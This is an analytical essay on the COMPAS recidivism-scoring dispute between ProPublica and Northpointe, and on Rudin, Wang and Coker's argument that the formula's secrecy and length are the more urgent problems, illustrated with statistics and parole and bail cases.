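# Cynthia Rudin on COMPAS and "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction"

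## The dispute over COMPAS and the three positions in it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial questionnaire and scoring program. Courts, jails, prisons and probation offices in the United States use it to estimate how likely a person is to commit another offence. Northpointe developed it in 1998. The company has traded as equivant since 2017, but most of the literature still calls it Northpointe. Northpointe publishes the general form of the calculation but not the numbers in it, so nobody outside the company can recompute a score.

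In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied it, and a long argument followed over what a fair score would be. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took a third position in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, arguing that both sides were debating the fairness of a formula that neither the public nor the defendants could see, and that this secrecy was the more urgent problem.

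The scores can affect decisions at almost every stage after an arrest. Broward County, Florida, which supplied most of the evidence in this dispute, used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Wisconsin judges may consider them at sentencing, under conditions the state's Supreme Court set in the 2016 Loomis case. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections reports that in fiscal year 2025 it assessed people with COMPAS from intake onward, and that the results influenced which programmes they entered and how officers supervised them.

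Jails also use COMPAS to decide where to house people. Severson (2026) describes this at a New Mexico jail in a draft report, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. Staff there run COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to sort people into minimum, medium or maximum security, and they overrode its recommendation in about 4.8% of cases. Welch (2025), in *Risk Assessments in Nebraska's Criminal Justice Agencies*, lists COMPAS as widely used in probation, parole and sentencing, but Nebraska's own agencies use two competing tools. Equivant now also offers a newer version, which its *Get to Know The Northpointe Suite* calls COMPAS-R Core. The dispute is about the older version, mostly as Broward County used it in 2013 and 2014.

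### From answers to a score

A full assessment has 137 items and takes about an hour, including an interview, according to a profile by the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance. Some items, such as past arrests, are matters of record. Others depend on what the person chooses to answer, such as how hard it is for them to find a job paying above minimum wage.

Each risk score draws on only some of the items. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe explains the route for the violent recidivism score, where recidivism means a new offence after the assessment. The program first combines related items into subscales: nine items make up History of Violence, five make up History of Noncompliance, and eleven cover problems with work and education. It then multiplies each subscale, and two ages, by a weight, and adds up the results:

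V = w₁·(violence) + w₂·(noncompliance) + w₃·(work and education) − w₄·(current age) − w₅·(age at first arrest)

Here V is the violent raw score and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The guide prints all five as w, but they can differ because Northpointe set each one by how strongly its input was associated with new violent offences in the company's study data. The minus signs mean that being older, or having been first arrested later in life, lowers the score. Northpointe has not released the weights' values, and Severson still described them as proprietary in 2026. A second score, for general recidivism, covers any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. It relies on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

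Because raw scores are hard to read, COMPAS converts each one into a decile score from 1 to 10 by ranking the person against a reference population, which Northpointe calls a norm group. In Northpointe's reference sample of 7,381 people, violent raw scores ran from −4.06 to 1.85. Scores of −2.0 or lower fell in deciles 1 to 4, which count as low risk, and scores above −1.2 fell in deciles 8 to 10, which count as high. A decile is a rank, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Agencies can choose among several norm groups (jail, probation, prison and parole, or a composite, separately for men and women), so the same raw score can produce different deciles in different places.

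A worked example in Northpointe's guide illustrates how much age affects the violent risk score. A 51-year-old man has five prior arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences, which put him in the top decile on History of Violence. He was first arrested at 33 and has no history of noncompliance. His violent risk score is 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

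### ProPublica's findings and Northpointe's reply

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article, that the software was "biased against blacks". The same four reporters published the statistics behind the article alongside it, in a methods paper titled *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked up their later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. Their best-known analysis used 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

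The table gives the results for the two largest groups. The error rates are ProPublica's, and the other percentages are calculated from the counts that Larson and colleagues published.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Received a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
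| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those with a low score | 35% | 29% |

The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people who did reoffend but had a low score, was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica's main argument was that the program was about equally accurate for the two groups overall but tended to make opposite kinds of mistakes about them. The reporters also fitted a regression, which they took to show that race still predicted a higher score after adjustment for age, criminal record and later reoffending.

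Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. Their central point was that a given score meant about the same risk whatever the person's race. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so such a score was, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong about a white defendant. The score also ranked people about equally well within each group. On ProPublica's own figures, if two people were picked at random from the same group, the one who reoffended sooner had the higher score about 62% of the time, whichever group it was. Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting the base rate, meaning the share of each group that reoffends.

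Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, which inflates the false positive rate. But the racial disparity remained when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. The false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the ratio between the rates rose from about two to about three.

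One of ProPublica's counter-arguments is also weak. In its point-by-point answer, ProPublica cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score raises the odds that a person will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This doesn't follow, because the ratio has to be multiplied by each group's starting odds, which were higher for Black defendants. The result is the table's 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, the reverse of what ProPublica concluded.

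### Why both sides can be right

Both sides' main figures come from the same people and the same scores, and neither side miscounted. They were measuring different things, and simple arithmetic ties the two together. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

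FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose a score meets Northpointe's standard, with a PPV of 0.6 in each of two groups, and also misses the same share of reoffenders in each, with an FNR of 0.4. In a group of 1,000 people where half reoffend, the score flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in total, and 200 of them are false alarms. Those 200 are among the 500 people who did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.

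In another group of 1,000 people, 30% reoffend, and the score flags 180 of those 300 reoffenders. Those 180 are again 60% of the people flagged, so 300 people are flagged and 120 of them are false alarms. Since 700 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or 17%. Although nobody treated the groups differently, the false positive rate is more than twice as high in one of them.

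The Broward gap is partly this effect. If white defendants had reoffended at the Black defendants' rate of 51%, with their PPV and false negative rate unchanged, the formula would put their false positive rate at 38% instead of 23%. That is about two thirds of the way to the Black defendants' 45%. The rest comes from the other two terms, mainly the lower false negative rate for Black defendants. This calculation can't explain why the groups' scores or arrest rates differ.

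The conflict also arises outside COMPAS. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), Richard Berk and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to satisfy all kinds of fairness at once, except in trivial cases, and they name differing base rates as the major complication in practice. The conflict would disappear if predictions were perfect or the two groups had equal base rates, but in Broward County COMPAS made errors and the base rates differed.

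So the numbers alone can't settle the dispute. Someone who was never going to reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is their chance of getting a damaging label, while a judge who has to act on a score has reason to care about what it predicts. Both sides also face the difficulty that the base rate here is a rate of new *arrests*. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score can satisfy Northpointe's standard while reproducing that difference.

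### Rudin's position

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who works on interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow how they reach each prediction. She posted the COMPAS paper as a preprint with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker in November 2018, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published it on 31 January 2020. The journal ran six invited commentaries with it, by Shawn Bushway, Alexandra Chouldechova, Sarah Desmarais, Brandon Garrett, Greg Ridgeway, and the Northpointe researchers Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, followed by a rejoinder from Rudin, Wang, and Coker. Mendoza had also co-written Northpointe's 2016 reply to ProPublica. Rudin also has a stake, since she co-developed several of the simple models that the paper recommends in place of COMPAS.

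Definitions of fairness compete and largely exclude one another, so Rudin and colleagues think the search for a fair score is stagnating. But they call transparency "readily obtainable" because an agency can use a model whose full formula is public. They have two complaints about COMPAS. It is proprietary, so nobody can check an individual calculation or verify the company's description of the method. It is also complicated, with up to 137 inputs, and every additional input is another chance for a typing error. Fixing one of these problems would not automatically fix the other; a public formula, for example, can still be very long.

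To show how openness changes the argument, Rudin and her coauthors use one of the simplest possible models: predict an arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under, and no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, this rule has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for African Americans than for white people, and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for white people. ProPublica objected to the same pattern in COMPAS, where the gaps are larger. The pattern arises here because the median age at assessment was 27 for African Americans and 33 for white people, so a rule that targets the young flags more African Americans. Because the rule is open, people who disagree about its fairness can see that they disagree about whether to use age in this way.

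Their second argument is that openness is itself a kind of fairness. They argue that a person whose liberty depends on a calculation should be able to see and contest it, whatever its error rates. They point out that Northpointe did not explain in its 2016 reply how a complicated or proprietary model benefits the justice system.

The claim that transparency has to come first is stronger for some purposes than for others. ProPublica calculated its error rates, and Northpointe its predictive values, from scores and later arrests, and neither calculation required the formula. Without the formula, though, outsiders can't establish why the error rates differ, whether race or a proxy for it contributes to the score, or whether a particular person's score is correct. Transparency also wouldn't settle which definition of fairness a county should adopt, and Rudin and her co-authors don't say that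 it would.

Underneath the disagreement about priorities there are three questions of fact:

- Does COMPAS depend on race beyond what age and criminal record explain? ProPublica concluded from its regression that it does, and Northpointe rejected that analysis. Rudin, Wang and Coker hold that the regression rested on a wrong assumption about age.
- Does secrecy hide errors in people's scores? Northpointe's guide presents surprising scores, such as a low violence score for someone with a violent past, as the normal result of weighing several factors together. Rudin and her co-authors suspect that many of them come from wrong or missing inputs.
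- Can a short public rule predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does? If it can, the case for buying a secret formula and an hour-long questionnaire to estimate risk becomes hard to make.

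## Does COMPAS depend on race once age is accounted for?

The equation in Northpointe's guide has no term for race. Race could still be linked to the scores if other inputs, such as the questions about work and education, tend to raise the scores of Black defendants. So the question is whether Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants of the same age with similar criminal records.

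### ProPublica's regression

Larson and colleagues applied logistic regression to data on 6,172 people. This method estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The outcome was a medium or high general recidivism score, and the factors were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

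The coefficient for being Black was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms, and e^0.477 is about 1.61, so the odds of a medium or high score were 61% higher for a Black defendant than for a white defendant who matched on the other factors. ProPublica reported the result as "45 percent more likely", which compares probabilities for one particular kind of person. Under the model, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later reoffending had an 18% chance of a medium or high score. An otherwise identical Black man had a 26% chance, which is 45% higher. The coefficient for the violent score was larger, at 0.659.

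Northpointe objected that the regression was misspecified. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it was testing whether race was related to the score after adjusting for other factors, not trying to predict who would reoffend. That is a reasonable aim, but the regression can only achieve it if it adjusts for those factors properly.

Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on 5,759 people and got a similar coefficient, 0.521. They had rebuilt the data from ProPublica's raw files, which may have helped them avoid a processing mistake described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). So they dispute how the regression handled age, not whether it produces a large coefficient for race.

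Rudin and colleagues described ProPublica's treatment of age differently in two versions of their paper. The published version correctly says that ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone within a group alike. The preprint's abstract wrongly says that the analysis "assumed linearity in age", which would mean that each extra year changes the outcome by the same amount. The formula in Northpointe's guide is linear in age.

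### How the score falls with age

Rudin's team set out to recover the effect of age from the scores themselves. They started from the guide's equation for the violent score, in which current age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower the score. At any given age, the lowest possible score should therefore belong to someone who has just had their first arrest and who has the lowest possible value on every subscale. For that person the two ages are equal, so the equation reduces to:

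lowest score at a given age = constant − (w₄ + w₅) × age

Here w₄ and w₅ are the secret weights on the two ages. If the equation is exact, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, whatever the weights are. This test doesn't require most of the inputs, but it does require the data to include such a person at nearly every age. At most ages, Rudin and colleagues found somebody with no criminal history whose current age was also their age at first arrest. They couldn't check those people's answers about work, education and drug use because the answers are not public.

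The lowest scores formed a smooth, curved edge that fell steeply among young people and more slowly among older ones. The authors removed a few people whose recorded ages looked wrong (fewer than ten for each score) and fitted joined straight lines, called an age spline, to the rest of the edge. The table gives the slopes of the lines, with ages rounded.

| Score | Age range | Change in raw score per year of age |
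|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violent | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violent | Over 48 | −0.026 |

To read the spline as part of the COMPAS formula, Rudin and her coauthors also had to assume that the score is the sum of a separate term for each input, that only the two age terms can be negative, and that people with a first arrest at their current age and nothing on the subscales have the lowest score for their age. These assumptions are plausible, but only Northpointe can confirm them. The spline also probably combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, since the two are equal for most of the people along the edge.

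The curve doesn't seem to be an accident of the sample having many more young people than old people. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually low score, but the curve barely changed when Rudin and her coauthors used at most 150 people of each age. They also thought it unlikely that the people along the edge had picked up points from the unobserved subscales, because at many ages several people had exactly the same lowest score.

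Northpointe's response also makes the curve more credible. In their commentary, the company's researchers Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza objected that the guide gives a "clearly informal description" of the violent score, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker pointed out that the "informal description" is an equation, and took the objection as a sign that COMPAS does transform age before weighting it. Northpointe no longer defends the printed equation as the complete calculation, but it hasn't released the transformation, so the exact slopes remain a conjecture.

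If the spline is roughly right, ProPublica's age groups were too broad. On the general score, the spline falls from −1.58 at age 25 to −2.45 at age 45, a difference of 0.87 raw points, yet ProPublica put both ages in its middle group. On the violent score, the spline differs by 0.92 points between ages 18 and 24, which are both in the youngest group.

This matters for race because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. Both ages are in the middle age group, but the general score's spline differs by 0.34 points between them. A regression that ignores this difference can wrongly attribute some of it to race.

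### What is left after subtracting age

Next, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of age from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder with linear regression and three more flexible machine-learning methods. Each model used both ages and whatever criminal history items the researchers could compute. They then added race to see if the predictions improved. The table shows the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a prediction error in raw-score points.

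| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but only by about 2% to 3%. Rudin and her coauthors concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

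But a small drop in error can hide a meaningful gap between groups. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of the size. Suppose that half the people are Black, and that their scores are higher by a fixed amount d for reasons that the other inputs don't capture. A model without race has to guess halfway between the two groups. It is then off by an extra d/2 for everyone, which adds d²/4 to the average squared error. For the boosted trees on the general score:

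d²/4 = 0.521² − 0.506² ≈ 0.0154, so d ≈ 0.25

The same calculation for linear regression gives 0.22. The results are therefore compatible with a racial gap of roughly 0.2 raw points, about the effect of being four years younger for someone under 33. The true gap could be smaller, because the paper gives no margins of uncertainty for the errors. It could also be larger, because a model without race can partly make up for its absence by using other inputs correlated with race.

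Jabri (*Predictive Power at What Cost?*, 2019) found a similar pattern in other data on Broward County defendants. Adding information about people's neighbourhoods barely improved predictions of reoffending but substantially widened the racial disparities in risk scores.

Two tables in the COMPAS paper also disagree, and the paper doesn't explain why. The earlier table reports boosted trees that, as described, also used age and criminal history without race. Their error on the general score is 0.507, almost exactly what the later table reports *with* race. The linear models show the same mismatch, so it isn't just randomness in fitting the trees. The inputs or the sample probably differed in some way the paper doesn't describe. The mismatch is about as large as the effect the study was trying to measure.

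### The missing inputs

A bigger problem is that Rudin and colleagues lacked most of the items COMPAS uses. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 questionnaire items are not predictors in the risk model. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 items for each of the two scores, but they could compute only 4 of these for the general score and 11 for the violent score. They had none of the items on work, education or substance abuse.

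They tested race because they expected those missing subscales to be highly correlated with it. Suppose Black defendants more often report difficulty finding a well-paid job, and COMPAS raises their scores for it. Black defendants would then score higher than white defendants of the same age with the same record, even though the formula doesn't include race. People could disagree about whether that is fair, but the scores would depend on race in a way that age and criminal history don't explain.

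The authors criticize other researchers for a version of this problem. They argue that fitting a model of COMPAS to the available inputs isn't valid, because those inputs will absorb the effects of the missing ones. Looking only at the lowest scores avoids this problem for age, if the assumptions hold. But the race test has the same problem, because it fits models to the available inputs.

The method may also not be very sensitive, because it found only a weak dependence on criminal history, which the guide lists among the main inputs to both scores. For the general score, the authors found no clear lower edge when they plotted the remainder against prior charges, and criminal history did surprisingly little to predict the remainder. For the violent score, they found a clear edge for the History of Violence items, but subtracting the effect of those items barely changed how well their models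 could predict the rest. They found no dependence on the History of Noncompliance items.

Rudin and her coauthors considered several possible explanations. COMPAS may really rely more on questions related to socioeconomic status than on people's criminal records, the data may be flawed or missing, or the scoring may be inconsistent. If the method can miss an input as important as criminal history, its failure to find a strong link to race isn't very reassuring.

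Northpointe pointed out one likely cause. COMPAS counts arrests, while the paper had counted charges, and a single arrest can lead to several charges. For the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues treated all charges with the same date as one arrest and redrew their plots for the general score. The new plots had a somewhat clearer lower edge, and the researchers now thought cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history. So their data probably caused at least part of the apparent weakness. They didn't report new race tests using arrests.

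Northpointe's other technical objection was about age at first arrest. To check that they had removed all of the effect of age, the authors had compared models with and without current age, and found almost the same errors. But both sets of models included age at first arrest, which is related to current age, so even the models "without age" had some information about current age. The authors replied that they had investigated age at first arrest and couldn't find any dependence on it.

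That reply doesn't settle the point, because even if COMPAS ignored age at first arrest, a model could use it to help infer current age. The guide lists age at first arrest as an input with its own weight, so the method's failure to detect it is another sign that the method can miss real inputs.

### What the reanalysis establishes about race

In the published abstract, Rudin and colleagues say COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" once the effects of age and criminal record are set aside. This is weaker than saying it does *not* depend on race, and their evidence supports only the weaker claim. They give a good reason to distrust ProPublica's coefficient but don't show the true value is zero.

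A more direct test would be to rerun ProPublica's regression with the age spline in place of the three age groups and see how far the race coefficient falls. Rudin and her coauthors acknowledge that the correct age term could mitigate this particular problem, but the paper doesn't include that regression. Since Black defendants were younger, the coefficient would probably shrink. But it was almost seven times its standard error in ProPublica's regression, and the paper doesn't show how much of it would disappear.

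The paper also cites Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), who addressed the same uncertainty by considering all the models of a given type that approximate COMPAS well, rather than choosing one. They looked for the models that depend on race the most and the least. This suits the problem because very different formulas can produce similar scores. If some good approximations hardly use race and others use it heavily, we can't tell from accuracy alone which is closer to the real formula.

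### Paired cases and error rates

ProPublica's article also supported its case by comparing pairs of defendants. One pair was Gregory Lugo, a white man with a score of 1, and Mallory Williams, a Black defendant with a score of 6. ProPublica listed three drunk-driving offences and a battery for Lugo, and two misdemeanours for Williams. Rudin and colleagues searched the county clerk's records and found only two drunk-driving cases for Lugo, both from the same day and so possibly from one arrest.

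This casts doubt on the record that ProPublica printed, but it doesn't explain why the scores were five deciles apart. The two defendants' ages or questionnaire answers might explain the gap, but the rejoinder doesn't give them. It also makes a stronger, more general objection that reporters can pick striking pairs from a large and error-prone database to support almost any hypothesis.

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica can't rely on the unequal error rates instead, because those rates don't adjust for age or criminal history, and the regression was meant to adjust for both. They illustrate this with a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. The rule uses only age, but it still has racial gaps of about 10 percentage points in each error rate. These gaps were consistent when the researchers split the data into ten random parts.

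In ProPublica's figures, the corresponding gaps for COMPAS were 21 and 20 points, so a rule that uses only age can produce gaps about half as large. "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" also cites a simple model, based on age and number of prior offences, that was as unequal as COMPAS by this measure. Unequal error rates therefore aren't enough to show that COMPAS depends on race beyond the effects of age and criminal record, though these comparisons don't prove that those two factors alone produce the COMPAS gaps.

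Rudin and her coauthors mention one alternative, which is to compare error rates only among people of the same age. A score would count as fair if its error rates were equal for Black and white defendants within each age group. But a score could meet this standard while targeting young people, and they point out that such a policy would still fall more heavily on Black defendants.

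## Does secrecy hide errors in people's scores?

Rudin and colleagues criticize COMPAS for its length and its secrecy. The length of the form affects how often mistakes happen, and secrecy affects whether anyone can trace what a mistake did to the score.

### How many forms would contain a mistake

With more than 100 questions, the authors write, "even a 1% error rate could cause multiple wrong entries" on almost every person's form. This is easy to check. If each of n items has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then:

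P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

P(two or more errors) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

If each of the 137 items had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of forms would contain at least one error and about 40% would contain two or more. For 95% of forms to contain two or more, the error rate would have to be about 3.5% per item. The 1% is only an illustration, and "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" gives no measured rate for COMPAS. Real errors probably cluster, for example when an interviewer is in a hurry, so more forms would have no errors and the rest would have more errors each.

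Most of the 137 COMPAS items measure needs rather than risk, so 137 is the wrong number for a risk score. For the violent score, Rudin and colleagues count 26 items, which is a better number. According to equivant, there are "six inputs only", but it seems to be counting a whole subscale as one input, and a wrong answer to any question in a subscale can change that subscale's value.

At a 1% error rate, about 23% of people would have at least one mistake among those 26 items, compared with 3% for a rule that needs only three items, such as age, sex and number of prior offences. The shorter rule is still much better, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if all 137 items were counted. Another problem is that some of the remaining questions ask about crimes by family members. Rudin and her coauthors doubt that an agency needs such private information even to assess someone's needs.

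### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" uses Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, as its main example of a harmful error. Rebecca Wexler, who then worked for the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in "Code of Silence" (*Washington Monthly*, 2017). Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to live waiting for him. The parole board denied him parole in July 2016, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct", which is separate from the recidivism scores.

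The problem was question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes. Rodríguez couldn't see the formula, but he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who would show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another man, changing only that answer from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

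Rodríguez complained, and that September a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody reran the assessment. In January 2017 he went back to the board with the same high score, and this time the commissioners granted him parole.

Rudin and colleagues write instead that Rodríguez couldn't change the outcome because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. According to Wexler, he did show this, fairly convincingly, and the prison still didn't change the score. A public formula would have spared him the investigation, which most prisoners couldn't have done, but it wouldn't have forced anyone to correct the form.

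The error was one of judgment rather than typing, because question 19 asks for the evaluator's opinion. New York's version of COMPAS already counted the official disciplinary record separately. Rodríguez found that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had answered no. If one person's impression can move a score from 8 to 1, the design looks faulty. This is probably the strongest point against secrecy in the case, because if the formula had been published, critics could have spotted the weight on question 19 before anyone was denied parole over it.

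### A mistake in a public score

Openness alone doesn't prevent errors. In 2017 San Francisco used the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation offers free. On 4 July police arrested Lamonte Mims for possessing a gun while he was on felony probation. A judge followed the score's recommendation and released him on 11 July with regular check-ins, according to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). Five days later Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed and killed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer. A jury convicted both of first-degree murder in 2024 and found that Decuir had fired the gun, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Pair of First-Degree Murder in 2017 Twin Peaks Killing*.

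Mims's score was wrong. ABC7 News reported that he had served three months in jail, but that the question about prior sentences was answered "no." His total of 6 allowed release with conditions. According to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*, the jail term should have added two points, enough for the tool to recommend against release.

Rudin and colleagues describe this as a mistyped entry. The head of the organisation that calculated the scores described something closer to a misreading, and promised to retrain staff in how jail sentences appear on criminal records. This difference affects the argument about length. If each item had a 1% chance of error, a nine-item form would contain an error about 9% of the time. But if one item is hard to read off a record, staff may get it wrong much more often, however short the form is. A spokesman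 for the district attorney told KPBS that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions".

Nobody in court caught the mistake. The prosecutor told the judge that he had reviewed the assessment and that it seemed to reflect everything in his file. The judge should also have had Mims's criminal record. Openness helped afterwards, because within weeks people could state which answer was wrong, how much it counted toward the score and what the tool should have recommended. Rodríguez needed other prisoners' forms to work out as much about his own assessment.

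### Low scores for people with serious records

To look for errors in COMPAS itself, Rudin and her coauthors searched the Broward data for people with serious criminal histories and low violent scores. They list 17 of them:

| Violent decile score | People | Prior arrests | Prior charges | Examples of prior charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 to 22 | 4 to 40 | Attempted first-degree murder, armed robbery |
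| 2 | 5 | 2 to 22 | 6 to 39 | First-degree murder, kidnapping |
| 3 | 5 | 9 to 24 | 16 to 36 | First-degree murder, home invasion robbery |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 | Aggravated battery with a deadly weapon |

These are charges, and prosecutors may have dropped some of them. Sarah Desmarais suggested in her commentary that convictions would be a better measure. Rudin and colleagues agreed, but they didn't have complete conviction data.

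"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" argues that such scores "should be impossible" unless someone entered an input wrongly or left it out. According to the paper, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, and scores barely change with age among older people, so nothing can cancel out a long record.

This doesn't follow from their own age spline. How many points someone can gain and still count as low risk depends on how low the curve has fallen by their age, not how steep it is there. On the spline, the lowest possible violent score is about −2.9 at age 25 and −4.2 at age 50. In Northpointe's reference sample, anything up to −2.0 counted as low risk. A 25-year-old could gain about 0.9 points from their record and other problems and still count as low risk, while a 50-year-old could gain about 2.2. Broward County may have used different cut-offs, but the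 general point would hold. The 51-year-old in the worked example from Northpointe's guide is such a case.

The list doesn't give people's ages, so it's hard to say how many of the 17 this explains. The six people with a score of 1 are the most puzzling, especially the one with 22 arrests. But COMPAS may give criminal record little weight, as the same paper's attempt to reconstruct the formula suggested. If so, low scores for people with long records are a normal result of the formula. That might be a good reason not to use COMPAS, but it's a different complaint from saying that staff typed in the wrong data.

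The mistake could also be in the researchers' data. Brubach, Desmarais and colleagues (2021) warn that datasets like ProPublica's can contain many measurement biases and errors. At the 3.75% error rate that ProPublica found in its own matching, about 270 people in its main analysis would be matched to someone else's criminal record. A search for the strangest combinations of score and record will tend to pick out those people. Rudin's team made much the same objection to ProPublica's paired cases.

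It is also not clear that the scores were bad predictions. The paper lists later charges for six of the 17 people, and those charges include serious violent crimes for only one of the six. This is weak evidence, since the paper lists only selected charges and some of the other 11 people may have been in prison.

Rudin and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the low scores come from mistakes in calculation, data entry or something else, "or even if they are errors at all". Anyone with the formula and the completed questionnaires could check all 17 scores quickly. So the list is better evidence that outsiders can't check COMPAS scores than that the scores are wrong.

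### What the person scored can find out

"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" treats openness as a matter of procedural fairness, meaning fairness in how officials reach a decision. A score could meet every statistical definition of fairness and still be miscalculated for one person.

Eric Loomis made a version of this argument in court. In 2013 Wisconsin charged him with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge, relying partly on a COMPAS assessment, sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a secret method violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

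The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2016. According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the ruling, *State v. Loomis*, the justices reasoned that Loomis could have checked the inputs himself because COMPAS used only public data and his own answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Written Description's *Rebecca Wexler on IP* (2017) notes.

The Wisconsin court's reasoning covers wrong inputs but not their effect on the score. It also wouldn't apply to Rodríguez's case, because the answer that hurt him was an evaluator's opinion, not public data or something he had said.

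The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS assessment must also carry five written warnings:

- The formula is proprietary, so nobody can disclose how it produces the scores.
- The scores rely on group data and can't identify specific high-risk individuals.
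- No study had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population.
- Studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions that corrections staff make after sentencing.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that these warnings are unlikely to change much. Judges don't learn from them how serious the criticisms are or how far to discount a score, and people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it.

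Northpointe replied to Rudin that every agency using COMPAS "already has full access" to the variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues answered that "the agency" doesn't include the person being scored. Some decision-makers may also lack access. Wexler reports that the New York parole board had no idea how the formula produced Rodríguez's score.

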